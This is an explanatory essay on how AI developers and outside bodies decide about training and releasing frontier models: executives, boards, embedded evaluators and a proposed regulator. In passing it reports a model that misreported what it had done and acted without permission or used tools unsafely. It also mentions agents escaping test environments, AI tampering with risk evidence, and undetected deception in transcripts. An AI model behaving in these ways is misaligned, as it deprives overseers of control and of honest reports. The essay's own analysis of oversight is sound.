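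Decisions about access can also carry much more risk than they seem to, because whoever approves a test accepts the combined risk of all its runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that companies testing its models' hacking abilities work with reduced safeguards. These tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. If one run in 10,000 ended with an agent breaking out of its test environment, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one escape.

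A company can end a pause at any time, so the strict rule applies mainly to the decision to restart. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first large phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In Fisher's model, waiting is valuable because it allows this kind of learning.

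### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release plans can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors.

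The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when the decision to proceed depends in major part on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Extra approval makes sense here because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything its rivals are also doing.

The reports sometimes come after the decisions. Anthropic can start using a new model internally and publish its analysis up to 30 days after determining that the model may pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable.

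At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI made this committee independent in 2024, it chose Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Quartz reports that it can also approve the risk assessments behind a launch.

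Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve its plan when a model reaches a warning threshold for dangerous capabilities. All the approving bodies named in the framework belong to Google.

The table shows how the three parts of independence apply to the two companies with the more detailed procedures. The company itself usually proposes a release, so the decider has to be independent of the company as well as of the model.

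| Body | Power | Role | Interest | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Decide | Not independent | No rule against holding shares | Report by company experts, with feedback |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Approve only when marginal risk plays a major role | Partly independent | Not specified | The same report and internal feedback |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Not independent | Not specified | Reports from company staff |
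| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects | Not independent | Not specified | The group's recommendations |
| OpenAI's board committee | Oversees and can delay a release | Partly independent | Not specified | Briefings from leadership |

Anthropic's policy bars an outside reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The policy has no such rule for the executives who make the decision. Since the company's shares began trading in November 2026, any shareholder can see within hours how investors react to a delay.

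The members of OpenAI's board committee can stop a release, and they have less reason than the executives to want it to go ahead. But company leaders brief them on the test results, and if those leaders leave out a worrying result, the committee may never use its power.

### What the deciders read

Executives can't read all the raw evidence on a frontier model, so they rely on reports. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, reports to the Safety Advisory Group included "a summary of the latest evidence". This need not be a problem if the people who write the summary are careful and independent of the product team, but it becomes one if the developer's own models did much of the underlying work.

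In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. Analysts would then have to consider whether an AI system had tampered with key evidence. Anthropic already uses its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, as it notes in an index published in September 2026. According to those ratings, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The ratings may be accurate, but readers of the index can't tell whether they overestimate or underestimate what Claude did.

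Such measurements can affect whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report. It must do so only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. One way a model can cross the threshold is if AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In November, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

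That finding doesn't settle the matter. Since July, the policy has excluded cases in which AI's help only offsets a slowdown that has other causes. But this test is hard to apply, and Anthropic applies it to itself. In February, Anthropic conceded that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The trust can request an outside review even if Anthropic sees no need for one, and Anthropic has also arranged several voluntarily.

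Someone could check a grading model by reading raw transcripts, as the operations manager does with customer records. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test conversations contain deception that the grader missed. A random sample of 400 has about a 56% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 1,400 has a 95% chance. No chief executive will read 1,400 transcripts before each release, but staff or outside evaluators could, if they choose the sample themselves and can report directly to whoever decides.

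### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

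Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives the fullest account, relaying the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. It also tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

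These faults would weaken any approval step that relies on the agent to ask first and report honestly. OpenAI spared its customers that problem by keeping the model from the public.

Press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI. They don't name the person who made it or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board committee took part. The evidence came from internal tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations in which the model did worse. So outsiders know why OpenAI refused, but they can't check the results or tell how close the decision was.

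The shelving shows that insiders can refuse a release only days or weeks away. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had just added two other models to its range and had more on the way, so the decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might have. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. A company with no other product to sell and no outside scrutiny might have decided differently.

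OpenAI also paused training twice. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deploying its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, it temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks involving external tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

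Under that condition, OpenAI judges its own safeguards. It has not publicly named a person who must approve the restart or described a test the safeguards must pass. Anthropic also judges its own progress, and will further delay its postponed training run if it isn't satisfied by January. Both companies leave the decision about when it is safe to build the next model to the people who want to build it.

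### The developers' case for deciding themselves

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but for this reason it replaced that commitment in 2026 with plans that depend partly on what its rivals do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

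Competition is a reason for a developer not to promise a pause regardless of what rivals do. It's a weaker reason to keep the decision inside the company, because an independent decider could also take competitors into account. An outside authority with power over every developer would remove much of the problem. Anthropic accepts this, and says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

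Developers also know their models best, and the methods for testing them keep changing. In 2024, Anthropic stopped having its board approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. The company can't publish all of its evidence because some of it could help criminals or competitors, and few outside organisations have the expertise to judge it. Anthropic describes its external reviews as an experiment because no established procedures exist. Most of these obstacles would shrink if qualified outsiders had confidential access.

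In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He thinks a responsible company can lead others to follow its example, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

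thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the same strategy also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and is a poor bargain if the best company's safety practices are still inadequate. The examples of restraint don't settle this either. When a company refuses a release, outsiders learn that it can refuse. To estimate its detection rate, they would also have to know how many releases it should have refused and didn't.

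### Outsiders who inspect

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI has promised something similar.

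Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

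With access to internal systems and staff, METR can look for things that nobody thought to mention. For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR relied on material from Anthropic, the company whose report it was judging. Anthropic provided five passages it had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. A Reuters report carried by CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that experts worry because the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, but an evaluator that wants to be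 invited back may still hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its power, since bank supervisors can act against unsafe practices. METR can warn the public and embarrass the company, but it can't stop a release or a training run, so it doesn't own either decision.

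Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could ignore its auditor or break the pledge altogether without breaking the law.

### Outsiders who can refuse

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), government bodies or third parties they authorise would test and audit frontier models. If a model posed unacceptable risks to society, authorities could block its release, training or internal use. Developers would also have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, early enough for the review to prevent harm.

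Under the proposal, a developer would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance in capability before using the new model to improve the next generation. The authority could extend this period. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement. Anthropic is already trying out a 14-day version, which gives its researchers some time to study each new model.

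Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period far too short. He supposes that the danger he fears might arrive only six generations after rapid self-improvement starts. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposal for legislation. Even after a longer wait, the developer may proceed despite worrying results unless an authority extends the period.

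An outside authority could also make mistakes. It might block a model that would have helped hospitals or defended computer networks, and it would have less reason than the developer to care about the lost benefit. It could lack staff who understand the evidence, or come under political pressure to approve. If it saw only the developer's report, it would be no better informed than OpenAI's board committee after a briefing from company leaders. Amodei's proposal would require embedded evaluators as well as the power to block, so the authority could hear directly from people who have searched the developer's systems.
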